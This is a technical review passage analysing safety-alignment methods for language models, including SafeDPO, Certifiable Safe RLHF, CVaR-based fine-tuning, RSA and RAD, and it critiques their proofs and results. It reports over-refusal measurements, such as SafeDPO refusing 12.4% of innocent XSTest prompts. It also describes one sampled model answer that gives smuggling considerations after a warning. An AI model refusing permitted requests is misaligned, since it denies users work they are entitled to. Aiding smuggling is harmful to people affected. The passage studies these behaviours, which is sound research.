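The main assumption is that the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least $\delta > 0$ on every prompt. This is mild if the model can always refuse. The proof also assumes that rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. It replaces the infinite penalty with a finite charge $K$ for each harmful response, and shows that the optimal policy's share of harmful responses is at most $\epsilon$ on every prompt once

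$$K \;\ge\; (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

Suppose rewards span 10 points, β is 0.1, and the reference policy answers safely only once in a thousand attempts. A penalty of 12.1 is then enough to bring harmful responses below one in a million. In theory, a moderately large penalty can enforce a nearly absolute rule, provided it applies to every harmful response.

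The theorem describes the optimum, which DPO never quite reaches on this data. When the safe response must always be preferred, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the responses widens, so training has no natural end. Kim and colleagues stopped after three passes through the data. SafeDPO also discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe, so it learns nothing from a prompt if the dataset contains only unsafe answers to it. These may be the prompts where the original model was most dangerous.

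### How SafeDPO compares with Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF from the same version of Alpaca-7B, on about 27,000 pairs. GPT-4 judged all of SafeDPO's test responses harmless. Human reviewers saw much less difference between the methods, rating 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's. They rated about half of each model's responses helpful. With 200 responses per model, a gap of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. SafeDPO's clearer advantage is its far simpler training. It also worked on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with the cost model classifying 95.5% to 97.9% of responses as harmless.

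A mean can be misleading, as one of the paper's side experiments shows. The first-round cost model gave Safe RLHF a mean cost of −11.8 and SafeDPO a mean cost of −7.7, which makes Safe RLHF look safer. But 8.75% of Safe RLHF's responses had a positive cost, compared with 4% of SafeDPO's. Kim and colleagues attribute Safe RLHF's good scores to its training against nearly the same scoring models, since its lead disappeared under independent judges.

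### A fixed penalty that still limits the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a constant penalty that applies only when the mean cost exceeds the threshold $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - b,\; 0\big)$$

Training also includes the usual KL penalty. The formula resembles RePO's, but it averages before taking the positive part, so harmless responses still offset harmful ones. The paper describes the objective as enforcing safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". In the two-response example with a threshold of 0, every λ above 0.5 gives the same policy as Safe RLHF, which produces A half the time. The fixed penalty removes the need to find the right λ, because any large enough value works.

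The certificate also bounds the mean cost. By Theorem 4.1, if rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the optimal policy's mean cost is at most $b + \epsilon$. The proof requires the best policy under the limit to have a mean reward of at least zero. If that reward can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, λ must be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

The theorem may guarantee very little at the settings Pandit and colleagues used. Their cost is a probability between 0 and 1, and they set λ to 20. If rewards can reach 10, the theorem allows the mean cost to exceed the threshold by 0.5, which is half the cost's range. A larger λ would tighten the bound, but at λ = 30 the model already lost many helpful answers.

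The threshold is also unclear. The paper lists −0.4 and −0.5, but an average of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be that low. If the sign follows Safe RLHF's convention, the limits are 0.4 and 0.5. A batch in which 40% of responses are certainly harmful and 60% are certainly harmless would then incur no penalty.

Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee for single responses, but it applies to selection after training. The system samples $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda \max(c - b, 0)$. If at least one candidate has a cost of $b$ or less, the chosen response's cost is at most $b + \epsilon$, under the same condition on λ. Adding a standard refusal to the candidates would ensure that at least one has a cost that low. In a test with 80 prompts and 10 candidates per prompt, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when Safe RLHF's model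 supplied the candidates.

### A cost model without rankings

Much of the improvement in Certifiable Safe RLHF comes from a new cost model. Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless ones with alarming words, and used its predicted probability that a response is unsafe as the cost. They argue that Safe RLHF's harm rankings can give a safe response a cost above zero merely because another safe response is safer.

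Their calculation assumes far more ranking terms than label terms for that response. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison includes a label term for each response. With that weighting, if the safer response has a cost of −0.9, the other's cost settles at −0.45, which still counts as safe.

The experiments are more convincing. Human evaluators judged responses to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test that tries to get around safety training:

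| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Lagrange multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change helps alone, and the two together help most. But all four versions limit average harm, so these results support a better cost score and a firmer penalty but aren't evidence for a limit on every response. They also conflict with Dai and colleagues' earlier finding that a plain safety classifier is a poor source of cost. The new training examples, which include innocent uses of alarming words, may explain the difference.

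The new model's advantage over other methods is smaller in direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts from the researchers' own test set. When human judges compared harmlessness, the new model's win rate was 59.5% against Safe RLHF but only 51.9% against SACPO, with each tie counted as half a win.

### The price in refusals

A strict rule leaves no room for a helpful answer that looks slightly dangerous, so one would expect more refusals. Kim and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 innocent ones that often sound harmful, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, counting partial refusals as refusals:

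| Method | Innocent prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 15.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 14.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 0% |

SafeDPO refused 23 more innocent prompts than Safe RLHF and gave 31 fewer harmful answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of the prompts a model receives are harmful. If only one in a hundred were, the same rates would mean about 16 fewer harmful answers and 900 more refusals per 10,000 prompts. The real number of extra refusals would be lower, since most innocent questions are less confusing than XSTest's. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers in 200 attempts, but its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.5%.

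In the tests by Pandit and colleagues, human reviewers found that Certifiable Safe RLHF failed to answer 10.0% of XSTest's innocent prompts properly, compared with 11.6% for Safe RLHF. So the fixed penalty did not make the model more cautious than Safe RLHF did. The 11.6% is over three times the rate Kim and colleagues found for Safe RLHF, so rates from the two papers aren't comparable. Peng and colleagues did not test RePO for over-refusal. RePO raised Alpaca-7B's reward score by 1.01, but that score came from the same reward model that guided the training.

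### When the label is wrong

Strict rules depend heavily on where the line between safe and unsafe falls. In SafeDPO, the safety label overrides the judgement of helpfulness. The disagreements in BeaverTails suggest that annotators will sometimes wrongly mark a good answer as unsafe. When they do, the swap teaches the model to prefer a worse one.

RePO treats small scoring errors on one side of zero more gently. A harmless answer mistakenly given a cost of +0.1 incurs a penalty of only 0.1λ. But a harmful answer mistakenly given a cost of −0.1 incurs no penalty, and because RePO penalises only the positive part of the cost, the policy has no reason to prefer an answer with a cost of −5. Safe RLHF uses the ordinary cost, which does favour the −5 answer and so gives some protection against scoring errors near zero. RePO could regain this protection by penalising $\max(c + m, 0)$ for some safety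 margin $m$, but this would also discourage more borderline answers.

Neither method distinguishes frequent mild harm from rare severe harm. RePO raises λ equally for two policies with the same average positive part, even if one causes frequent mild harm and the other causes rare severe harm. The strict rule forbids both policies, but training reduces an average and never reaches zero harm. SafeDPO's labels record only whether a response is safe, not how severe the harm is.

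## Can training weigh the worst outcomes more heavily?

Training can weigh the worst outcomes more heavily by replacing the average harm over all responses with CVaR, the average harm over a chosen share of the worst ones. Harmless responses outside that share then can't offset the harmful ones inside it. Researchers first applied this idea to whole responses and later to each token.

### Training on the worst episodes

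Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to ordinary RLHF. Like Peng and colleagues, they object that Safe RLHF lets good responses offset toxic ones. Their own method, risk-averse RLHF, uses one reward model and has no limit. Let $R$ be the total reward of a response, and let $q_\alpha$ be the value that the worst share α of responses do not exceed. The policy then maximises

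$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \;\big|\; R \le q_\alpha\big]$$

Low values are bad here, so this is an average of the lowest rewards, not the highest costs.

The method builds on a standard way of estimating the gradient of CVaR. For a batch of $B$ responses, the estimate adjusts the probability of response $i$ with a weight of

$$\frac{R_i - \hat q_\alpha}{\alpha B} \;\;\text{if } R_i \le \hat q_\alpha, \qquad 0 \;\;\text{otherwise}$$

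where $\hat q_\alpha$ is the quantile measured in the batch. Suppose a batch has ten responses, α is 0.3, and the three lowest rewards are −4, −1 and 0. The measured quantile is 0, so the three weights are −4/3, −1/3 and 0. Training pushes down the worst response four times as hard as the second worst and ignores the seven best.

None of these weights is ever positive, so the estimate never directly reinforces a good response. A model that starts out badly would learn what to avoid but not what to do instead. To prevent this, Chaudhary and colleagues start from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and introduce risk aversion gradually. Training uses the whole batch for a set number of iterations. The number of responses it keeps then falls at a constant rate until only the target share remains. With a batch of 100 and a target of 20%, for example, training might keep all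 100 responses at first, then the worst 90, the worst 80, and so on down to the worst 20.

They also adjust β, the weight on the KL penalty, during training. Each update raises β by up to 2% if the policy is further than a target distance from the reference policy, and lowers it by up to 2% if the policy is closer.

The batch size limits how small the target share can be. With 128 responses per batch, a target of 1% leaves about one response to learn from at each step.

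### Results on the worst prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, to complete texts. In one task, the models had to write positive continuations of IMDB film reviews. In the other two, they had to write non-toxic continuations of texts from Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts, two collections with varying levels of toxicity. Public classifiers for sentiment and toxicity scored the results. In slides about the work, Chaudhary and colleagues list the methods they compared, including ordinary RLHF, supervised fine-tuning, DExperts, which steers a model while it generates text, and Quark, which trains a model to unlearn undesirable behaviour.

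They sorted the prompts from most to least negative or toxic. With GPT-2, risk-averse RLHF beat ordinary RLHF on film reviews and Jigsaw comments, particularly on the worst prompts. These are the scores for four of those prompts:

| Start of the text | Score of the start | Score after RLHF | Score after risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid | −2.99 | −1.50 | +0.69 |
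| Review that calls a television film cheap and boring | −2.92 | −2.84 | +0.29 |
| Comment that calls its subject stupid and unthinking | −3.60 | −3.47 | +0.49 |
| Comment that calls an article crap | −2.57 | −2.49 | +1.36 |

Risk-averse RLHF also did better than ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF trains for the average. Perhaps ordinary training stopped well short of its optimum, and concentrating on hard prompts was more efficient because they had the most room for improvement.

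The high-scoring completions aren't necessarily good. The first review called the film awful, then said the acting was fantastic. The comment with the highest score became a barely coherent remark about podcasts and article titles. The classifiers measure tone, so a model can raise its worst scores by changing the subject or contradicting the prompt.

These tasks also avoid the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because their only goal is a positive or non-toxic tone. In Safe RLHF, refusals would often get the lowest helpfulness rewards, so applying CVaR to that reward would train the model to refuse less. To reduce severe harm, the tail has to consist of the responses with the highest cost.

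### Rare bad prompts and rare bad answers

The objective above pools responses to all prompts before it selects the worst. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* instead calculates CVaR separately for the responses to each prompt, then averages the results over prompts.

These two versions can differ greatly. Suppose one prompt in 100 always leads to an answer with a reward of −10, and all other answers have a reward of 0. In the pooled version, the worst 1% of answers average −10. In the per-prompt version, CVaR is −10 for one prompt and 0 for the other 99, so the average is −0.1, the same as the ordinary mean. If every prompt led to a −10 answer 1% of the time, both versions would give −10. The per-prompt version therefore accounts for rare bad answers to common prompts, but safe prompts can still offset dangerous ones.

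The paper's main aim is to let users choose the level of caution after training. A small α might suit medical advice, where one severe error matters a great deal, and a larger α might suit creative writing. Training assigns a random α to each prompt in the batch and gives it to the policy as a second input. Another network predicts a cut-off η for that prompt and α. If $G$ is the reward minus the KL charge, the utility of a response is

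$$u = \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\eta - G,\,0)$$

All responses above the cut-off η have the same utility, so improving one further does not increase its utility. Below η, each one-point drop in $G$ lowers utility by $1/\alpha$ points. The cut-off settles at the $\alpha$-quantile of $G$. With α = 0.1, each response above η raises it by one step and each response below lowers it by nine, so the two effects balance when 10% of responses are below.

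The policy has several sets of weight adjustments, and a small network mixes them according to the desired level of risk, α. This gave more reliable control than writing the level into the prompt. A single model trained this way performed almost as well as separate models trained for each level. The main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters, and additional tests used models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion.

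A theorem covers levels of $\alpha$ that training did not include. If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value at every trained level, and neighbouring levels are at most $h$ apart, then it is within $\varepsilon + 2Lh$ at every level in the range, where $L$ is a constant. But the theorem doesn't ensure that $\varepsilon$ is small, because the paper proves only that training converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, and that point may be far from the best policy.

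### Measuring risk once or at every token

A *static* risk measure applies once, to the total cost of a finished response, while a *nested* one applies at every token, working backwards from the end.

Suppose a response has two tokens, each of which is independently bad with probability 0.1. The response has a cost of 100 if both tokens are bad and 0 otherwise. One response in 100 is therefore harmful, and the mean cost is 1. The worst 10% of responses contain all the harmful ones, so static CVaR is $1/0.1 = 10$.

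The nested calculation starts after the first token. If that token was bad, the second leads to a cost of 100 with probability 0.1, so the worst 10% of continuations have an average cost of 100. If the first token was fine, every continuation has a cost of 0. The calculation then moves back to the start, where the first token leads to a value of 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The worst 10% of these values average 100, so nested CVaR is 100.

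The *entropic risk measure* is another way to emphasise high costs. It is $\frac{1}{\mu}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\mu c}]$, where a larger μ gives more weight to the highest costs. The values for the example are:

| Measure | Applied once | Applied at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | 100 |
| Entropic, μ = 0.1 | 54 | 54 |

The static and nested entropic values agree because the logarithm from one step cancels the exponential in the next. Nesting the entropic measure therefore changes nothing when the whole cost arrives at the end of a response. Nesting CVaR changes its value a lot, and the difference grows with the length of the response. If harm required six bad tokens in a row, it would occur once in a million responses. Static CVaR over the worst 10% would be 0.001, while nested CVaR would still be 100.

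This sensitivity to unlikely sequences can also make nested CVaR far too pessimistic. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and each adds a cost of 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The mean total is 10, and the worst 10% of responses average about 15.5. Nested CVaR is 100, which is the total when every token adds a cost. A developer could explain to a regulator what a limit on the worst 10% of responses means, but a limit on nested CVaR has no such plain meaning.

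*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* acknowledges that static measures are easier to interpret and nested ones more conservative. It chooses nested measures because static ones generally lead to policies that depend on the history, not just the current state. This objection is weak for language models because the current state already includes the prompt and all the text so far. A better reason is that nested measures assign a value to each token, which makes a token-by-token training objective possible.

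### Ra-DPO and the risk of drift

In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) modified DPO using nested risk measures. (This is a different group from the one that bounded the duality gap.) Their method, Ra-DPO, addresses the risk of *model drift*, in which training moves a model so far from the reference policy that it loses some of its ability to reason and make decisions. They argue that the usual KL penalty may not control this risk tightly enough.

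Ra-DPO adds a term called the *sequential risk ratio* to the DPO loss:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t} \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(z \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response before position $t$, $z$ is a possible next token, and Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR. If Φ were the ordinary mean, each term would be the forward KL divergence between the two policies at that position. With CVaR, only the largest log-ratios count, and these belong to the tokens whose probability training has reduced most. Zhang and colleagues define Φ as concave, which would suit a measure of the smallest values instead, but they call CVaR convex when they explain the loss. Only the second description makes sense for a penalty on drift.

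The researchers tested Ra-DPO on film reviews with GPT-2 Large, on Anthropic's preference data with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. They report that it limited drift while improving performance. In the first two experiments, they tracked the KL divergence from the reference policy and how often the model ranked the preferred response higher. Neither measures how often a model does severe harm.

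### RSA's objections to Safe RLHF and SACPO

Most of the same researchers then presented risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA) in December 2025. They object that a risk-neutral limit can miss rare, severe harm, and that the KL penalty in Safe RLHF and SACPO doesn't adequately protect the model's reasoning and decision-making from drift. The second objection is empirical, but their experiments don't include a general test of reasoning that could support it.

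RSA sets a separate training problem for each token. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and the text so far, and let $z$ be the next token. $A^r(s_t,z)$ is the token's risk-adjusted advantage for reward, and $A^c(s_t,z)$ is the same quantity for cost. The new policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A^r(s_t,z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^c + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A^c(s_t,z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le d_t$$

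where $J^c$ is the current policy's cost and $d_t$ is the threshold. The KL divergence appears in the limit as well because it bounds how much a change of policy could add to the cost.

The printed formula for the value of a state takes a plain mean over the next token and applies the risk measure only to the state that follows. In text generation, that state is certain once the token is chosen, so there is no risk left to measure. Read literally, the formula gives the two-token example a value of 1, not 100. A later proof in the paper applies the risk measure to the choice of token, which is presumably what the researchers intended.

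RSA solves the problem with SACPO's two steps and fixed λ. The listed algorithm takes the threshold as an input but never uses it, so a developer has to find λ by trial, as with SACPO. Another version averages weights, as P-SACPO does.

### Errors in the two-step derivation

The exact solution to RSA's problem, with $Q^r$ and $Q^c$ as the risk-adjusted values of a token for reward and cost, is

$$\pi^*(z \mid s_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^r(s_t,z) - \lambda\,Q^c(s_t,z)}{(1+\lambda)\beta}\right)$$

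The KL penalty is $(1+\lambda)\beta$ because the divergence appears once in the objective and once, multiplied by λ, in the limit. The paper's Equation 12 rewrites this solution as the helpful policy $\pi_r$ multiplied by $\exp(+Q^c/\beta')$, with $\beta' = (1+\lambda)\beta/\lambda$. The plus sign would make harmful tokens more likely. It is probably a mistake, since the previous line has the correct minus sign. The formula would be right if $Q^c$ were a safety score like SACPO's.

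A less obvious error affects the first step. RSA defines $\pi_r$ as the result of training with a penalty of β, but the solution splits into two factors only if that penalty is $(1+\lambda)\beta$. In the earlier two-response example, with λ and β both equal to 1 and each response treated as a single token, the exact solution produces the harmful response A 27% of the time. Training for helpfulness with a penalty of 1, then for safety with $\beta' = 2$, produces A 50% of the time. To reach the exact solution, a developer would need to know λ before starting the helpfulness step, whereas SACPO uses λ only in the safety step.

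The Slater condition is also printed with the inequality reversed. It should require some policy to stay below the threshold by *at least* a margin ξ, but the printed version has *at most* ξ. Even a policy far above the threshold meets that version, so the condition rules nothing out. The bound on λ in the paper's next lemma needs the correct version.

The plus sign and the Slater condition are easy to correct and wouldn't affect a trained model. The wrong penalty matters more, because with it the two training steps don't solve the problem they were designed to solve, even in theory.

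### What the loss penalises

In the safety step, let $y_w$ be the safer response of a pair and $y_l$ the less safe one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(u - \kappa\,\beta\,\big[D(x,y_l) - D(x,y_w)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the DPO comparison, $D$ is the sequential risk ratio with $\pi_r$ in place of the reference policy, and κ sets the weight on $D$. Because training treats $D(x,y_w)$ as a constant, the only way to reduce the loss apart from the DPO part is to lower $D(x,y_l)$. This means keeping the next-token probabilities close to those of the helpful policy at every position in the *less safe* response.

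The cost of a response appears nowhere in $D$. Suppose the helpful policy gives a dangerous token a probability of 1% at some position in the less safe response. The table shows that position's contribution to $D$ after training changes this probability, with the other tokens rescaled to fit:

| New probability of the dangerous token | Φ is the mean | Φ is CVaR, worst 5% | Φ is CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
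| 10% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% (unchanged) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001% | 0.08 | 1.8 | 9.2 |

The ordinary mean penalises making the dangerous token ten times more likely about as much as nearly eliminating it. With CVaR over the worst 1%, nearly eliminating it adds almost a hundred times as much to $D$. The numbers would be the same for a harmless token. On its own, this term therefore limits drift, and its tail weighting works against the change that safety training should make.

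RSA's approach has a reasonable defence. In the exact solution with the correct sign, $\log(\pi_r/\pi^*)$ equals $Q^c/\beta'$ plus a constant, so the tokens with the largest log-ratios are also the most harmful ones, those in the tail of the cost. On this view, $D$ is a correction that lets the policy's own probabilities replace a cost model, much as DPO uses them to replace a reward model.

But this correspondence holds only once training reaches the optimum. At the start of the safety step, the two policies are identical, so every log-ratio is zero, however dangerous the tokens are. The training data don't measure the danger either, because each pair records which response is safer but not by how much.

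Any reduction in severe harm must therefore come mostly from the DPO part, which RSA shares with SACPO. The added term may still help indirectly, for example because a model that stays close to a competent policy is less likely to produce corrupted text.

### Win rates and broken baselines

In the first set of tests, the researchers trained models with RSA, SACPO, DPO and Ra-DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples. They started from the reproduction of Alpaca-7B that Dai and colleagues also used. To save memory, they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each and trained only a small set of added weights. For Safe RLHF, they used the three released Beaver models.

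DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's on the prompts from the SACPO experiments, 129 for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. In the chart of win rates, RSA achieves better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than SACPO and Safe RLHF.

However, the P-SACPO models in this comparison seem to have been faulty. On the red-team prompts, four of the six wrote answers about three to five times as long as Alpaca-7B's. The sample answers suggest that the extra length was filler. One warned against smuggling and then produced dozens of hashtags, and another advised against plagiarism and then kept repeating the same grammar exercise. Wachi and colleagues found that P-SACPO had the best balance of all their models, so these failures may come from the compressed training rather than the method. Still, RSA had the same compressed training and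 avoided them, which fits the idea that its extra term prevents harmful drift.

The samples don't show that RSA was always safer, either. When asked how to smuggle goods, the model trained with SACPO's two steps refused. The RSA model made by weight averaging warned against smuggling, but then described what to consider if the user was determined, and mentioned hiding goods from customs officials.

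The evidence about rare, severe harm comes from charts of harmlessness scores in eight categories, such as crime and physical harm. RSA's scores were less spread out than those of the other models, but there were only 83 prompts, so each chart covers about ten on average. The paper also maps RSA's outputs, and the harmful and helpful ones form clearly separate groups, but the map can't show how often harmful outputs occur.

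### Recognising danger in an agent's records

The researchers ran the second set of tests on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using a dataset of 569 multi-turn interactions covering 27 risk scenarios. The dataset's own paper, *R-Judge* (2024), describes it as a test of whether a model can identify risks in records of what an AI agent did. According to *StepGuard* (2026), each record contains a user's instruction, the agent's actions, the feedback from its environment and a safety label. The researchers, however, describe the dataset as a test of whether a model stays safe over long conversations.

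The results for records involving injection attacks, which typically hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads, were:

| Training | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records passed | Average of the two | F1 | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.00% | 39.72% | 51.9% | 56.02% | 100.00% |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 71.50% | 34.11% | 52.8% | 59.00% | 100.00% |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 72.50% | 36.45% | 54.5% | 60.29% | 99.52% |
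| SACPO | 83.00% | 22.90% | 52.9% | 62.52% | 95.89% |
| RSA, entropic | 91.00% | 30.84% | 60.9% | 68.68% | 99.76% |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.00% | 49.07% | 65.0% | 68.79% | 99.76% |

The researchers emphasise F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its warnings that are correct. The percentages are consistent with a test of 414 records (200 unsafe and 214 safe), fewer than the 569 in the dataset. On such a test, a model that called every record unsafe would have an F1 of 65.1%. Only the two RSA models did better, by less than four percentage points.

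The average of the first two columns is more informative because guessing gives 50%. On that average, the original model and SACPO were barely better than chance, while RSA with CVaR reached 65.0%. RSA with CVaR beat SACPO only because it raised fewer false alarms. It passed 105 of the 214 safe records, while SACPO passed 49, but it missed 38 of the 200 unsafe ones, while SACPO missed 34. RSA with the entropic measure missed only 18 of the unsafe records.

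RSA therefore improved the model's judgement of other agents' behaviour, even though its training data consisted of pairs of answers to ordinary prompts. This doesn't measure how the model would behave as the agent, since a model can recognise a dangerous action in a record and still take it when a user asks. The experiments also don't test the main claim about severe harm, which would require sampling many responses from RSA and SACPO and comparing the average cost of the worst ones.

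## Can the whole spread of harm be held below a reference model's?

Anyone who limits CVaR has to choose what fraction of responses, starting from the worst, to average. Comparing every part of the cost distribution with a reference model's avoids this choice. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tried to do this in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (March 2026) with a method called RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance). HC-RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues had published nine months earlier, guards against an unlucky test sample but limits only the mean.

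### Lower cost at every quantile

Let $Q_\pi(u)$ be the cost quantiles of the trained policy and $Q_{\text{ref}}(u)$ those of the reference policy. The trained policy has *first-order stochastic dominance* over the reference if

$$Q_\pi(u) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The trained policy's median cost is then no higher than the reference's, and the same holds for the 99th percentile and every other percentile. Equivalently, the trained policy exceeds any given cost no more often than the reference does.

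Dominance is attractive because of a classical result, which *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states for rewards. Applied to costs, it means that a policy with dominance over the reference model has an average no higher than the reference model's for *every* function of cost that never decreases. This matters because the learned cost is a poor measure of severity, so a cost of 5 might represent a harm a hundred times worse than a cost of 4. Dominance still guarantees that the policy's average severity is no higher than the reference model's, but only if the cost model never gives a milder harm a higher cost than a more severe one.

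Dominance also controls every *spectral risk measure*, a weighted average of the quantiles:

$$\rho_w = \int_0^1 w(u)\,Q(u)\,du$$

The weighting function $w$ is never negative, never decreases, and has a total area of 1, so a worse outcome never counts for less than a better one. If every quantile of the trained policy is at or below the reference's, multiplying by $w$ and adding up preserves the order. The mean and CVaR are both spectral risk measures. The table gives the weightings from the RAD experiments, with the settings used there:

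| Measure | $w(u)$ | Weight on the worst 10% | Weight on the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1$ | 10% | 1% |
| Linear | $2u$ | 19% | 2% |
| Power | $3u^2$ | 27% | 3% |
| Exponential | $3e^{3u}/(e^3-1)$ | 27% | 3% |
| CVaR | 10 above $u = 0.9$, otherwise 0 | 100% | 10% |

The experiments also used the Wang weighting, which comes from insurance pricing. Its formula, as printed, gives the worst 10% of outcomes only about 14% of the weight. Value at risk is not a spectral risk measure, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on anything worse.

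True dominance is hard to achieve. If a policy improves on the reference at 99 percentiles and is slightly worse at one, neither dominates the other. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen et al.) had to generalise the concept to make any two distributions comparable. Dominance also rules out some harmless changes. If a model's safest refusals move from a cost of −15 to −12, it fails the test even though nobody is worse off.

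### How RAD trains

RAD maximises the usual reward minus the KL penalty, with a new constraint in place of the limit on mean cost:

$$S(\pi) = \int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_\pi(u),\,0\big)\,du \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The score $S$ adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the trained policy is better, and κ is the improvement required. One round of training works as follows:

1. Sample responses from both policies and score them with the cost model.
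2. Pool each policy's costs across prompts and sort them into quantiles.
3. Add up the gaps where the trained policy's quantile is lower.
4. Update the policy to raise its reward and its score $S$, with weight λ on the score.
5. Raise λ if $S$ is below κ, and lower it if $S$ is above κ.

RAD calculates the third step with *optimal transport*, the mathematics of matching two sets of items with the smallest total penalty. Matching a trained model's response with harm score $x$ to a reference response with harm score $y$ adds a penalty of $\max(y-x, 0)$. Because this penalty is a convex function of $y-x$, the best matching pairs the lowest score with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, so its total penalty is exactly $S$.

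The best matching can change abruptly when a cost changes slightly, which makes gradients unreliable. RAD therefore adds an entropy term that spreads each response's match over several partners. The Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard procedure, finds this matching by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until each response has the right total weight.

This machinery is more a convenience than a necessity. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues had already used the same theorem to train language models in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024). They sorted the two lists and took gradients with the pairing held fixed. They also tried a smoothed version of sorting, and their results were robust to the choice.

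The policy update makes a more important approximation. The exact effect of a policy change on a quantile depends on how densely responses cluster around the cost at that quantile, but this density is unknown, so the update leaves it out. If we ignore the smoothing and suppose that every quantile has improved, a response earns a bonus of λ times the share of responses whose cost is at least as high as its own, so the bonus depends on the response's rank by cost rather than the size of its cost.

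Suppose two responses in the worst 1% have costs of 10 and 100. Their bonuses differ by at most 0.01λ, but would differ by 90λ if the density were included. Omitting the density matters most in the tail, where responses are sparse, so the approximation weakens the training signal where harm is most severe. Weighting the worst quantiles more heavily partly makes up for this, but the bonus still depends only on rank.

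### Getting worse costs nothing

A high score $S$ does not mean that the trained policy dominates the reference, because $S$ ignores every quantile that got worse. Take five responses from each policy, sorted by cost:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Trained policy | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 20 | 1.6 |
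| Gap that counts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |

The trained policy scores 2.4, so it satisfies the constraint for any κ up to 2.4. But its worst response has four times the cost of the reference's worst response, and its mean cost is also higher. The score would be the same if the worst cost were 2,000 instead of 20.

The policy update has the same problem. In this example, a response with a cost of 5 gets no larger a bonus than one with a cost of 20, because the only quantile at or above either cost is one that got worse. The entropy term does not help, since the penalty for matching the response that has a cost of 20 with any reference response is zero.

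We can measure what $S$ leaves out with a second score for the quantiles that got worse:

$$V(\pi) = \int_0^1 \max\big(Q_\pi(u) - Q_{\text{ref}}(u),\,0\big)\,du$$

Here $V$ is $15/5 = 3$. The fall in mean cost is always $S - V$, or $2.4 - 3 = -0.6$ in this case, so the mean rises by 0.6. Since $V$ can't be negative, $S$ is at least as large as the fall in the mean. Every policy that lowers the mean by κ therefore satisfies RAD's constraint, and so do some policies that raise the mean. In its unweighted form, the constraint is looser than the limit on average harm that it was supposed to improve on.

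### Does weighting the quantiles repair this?

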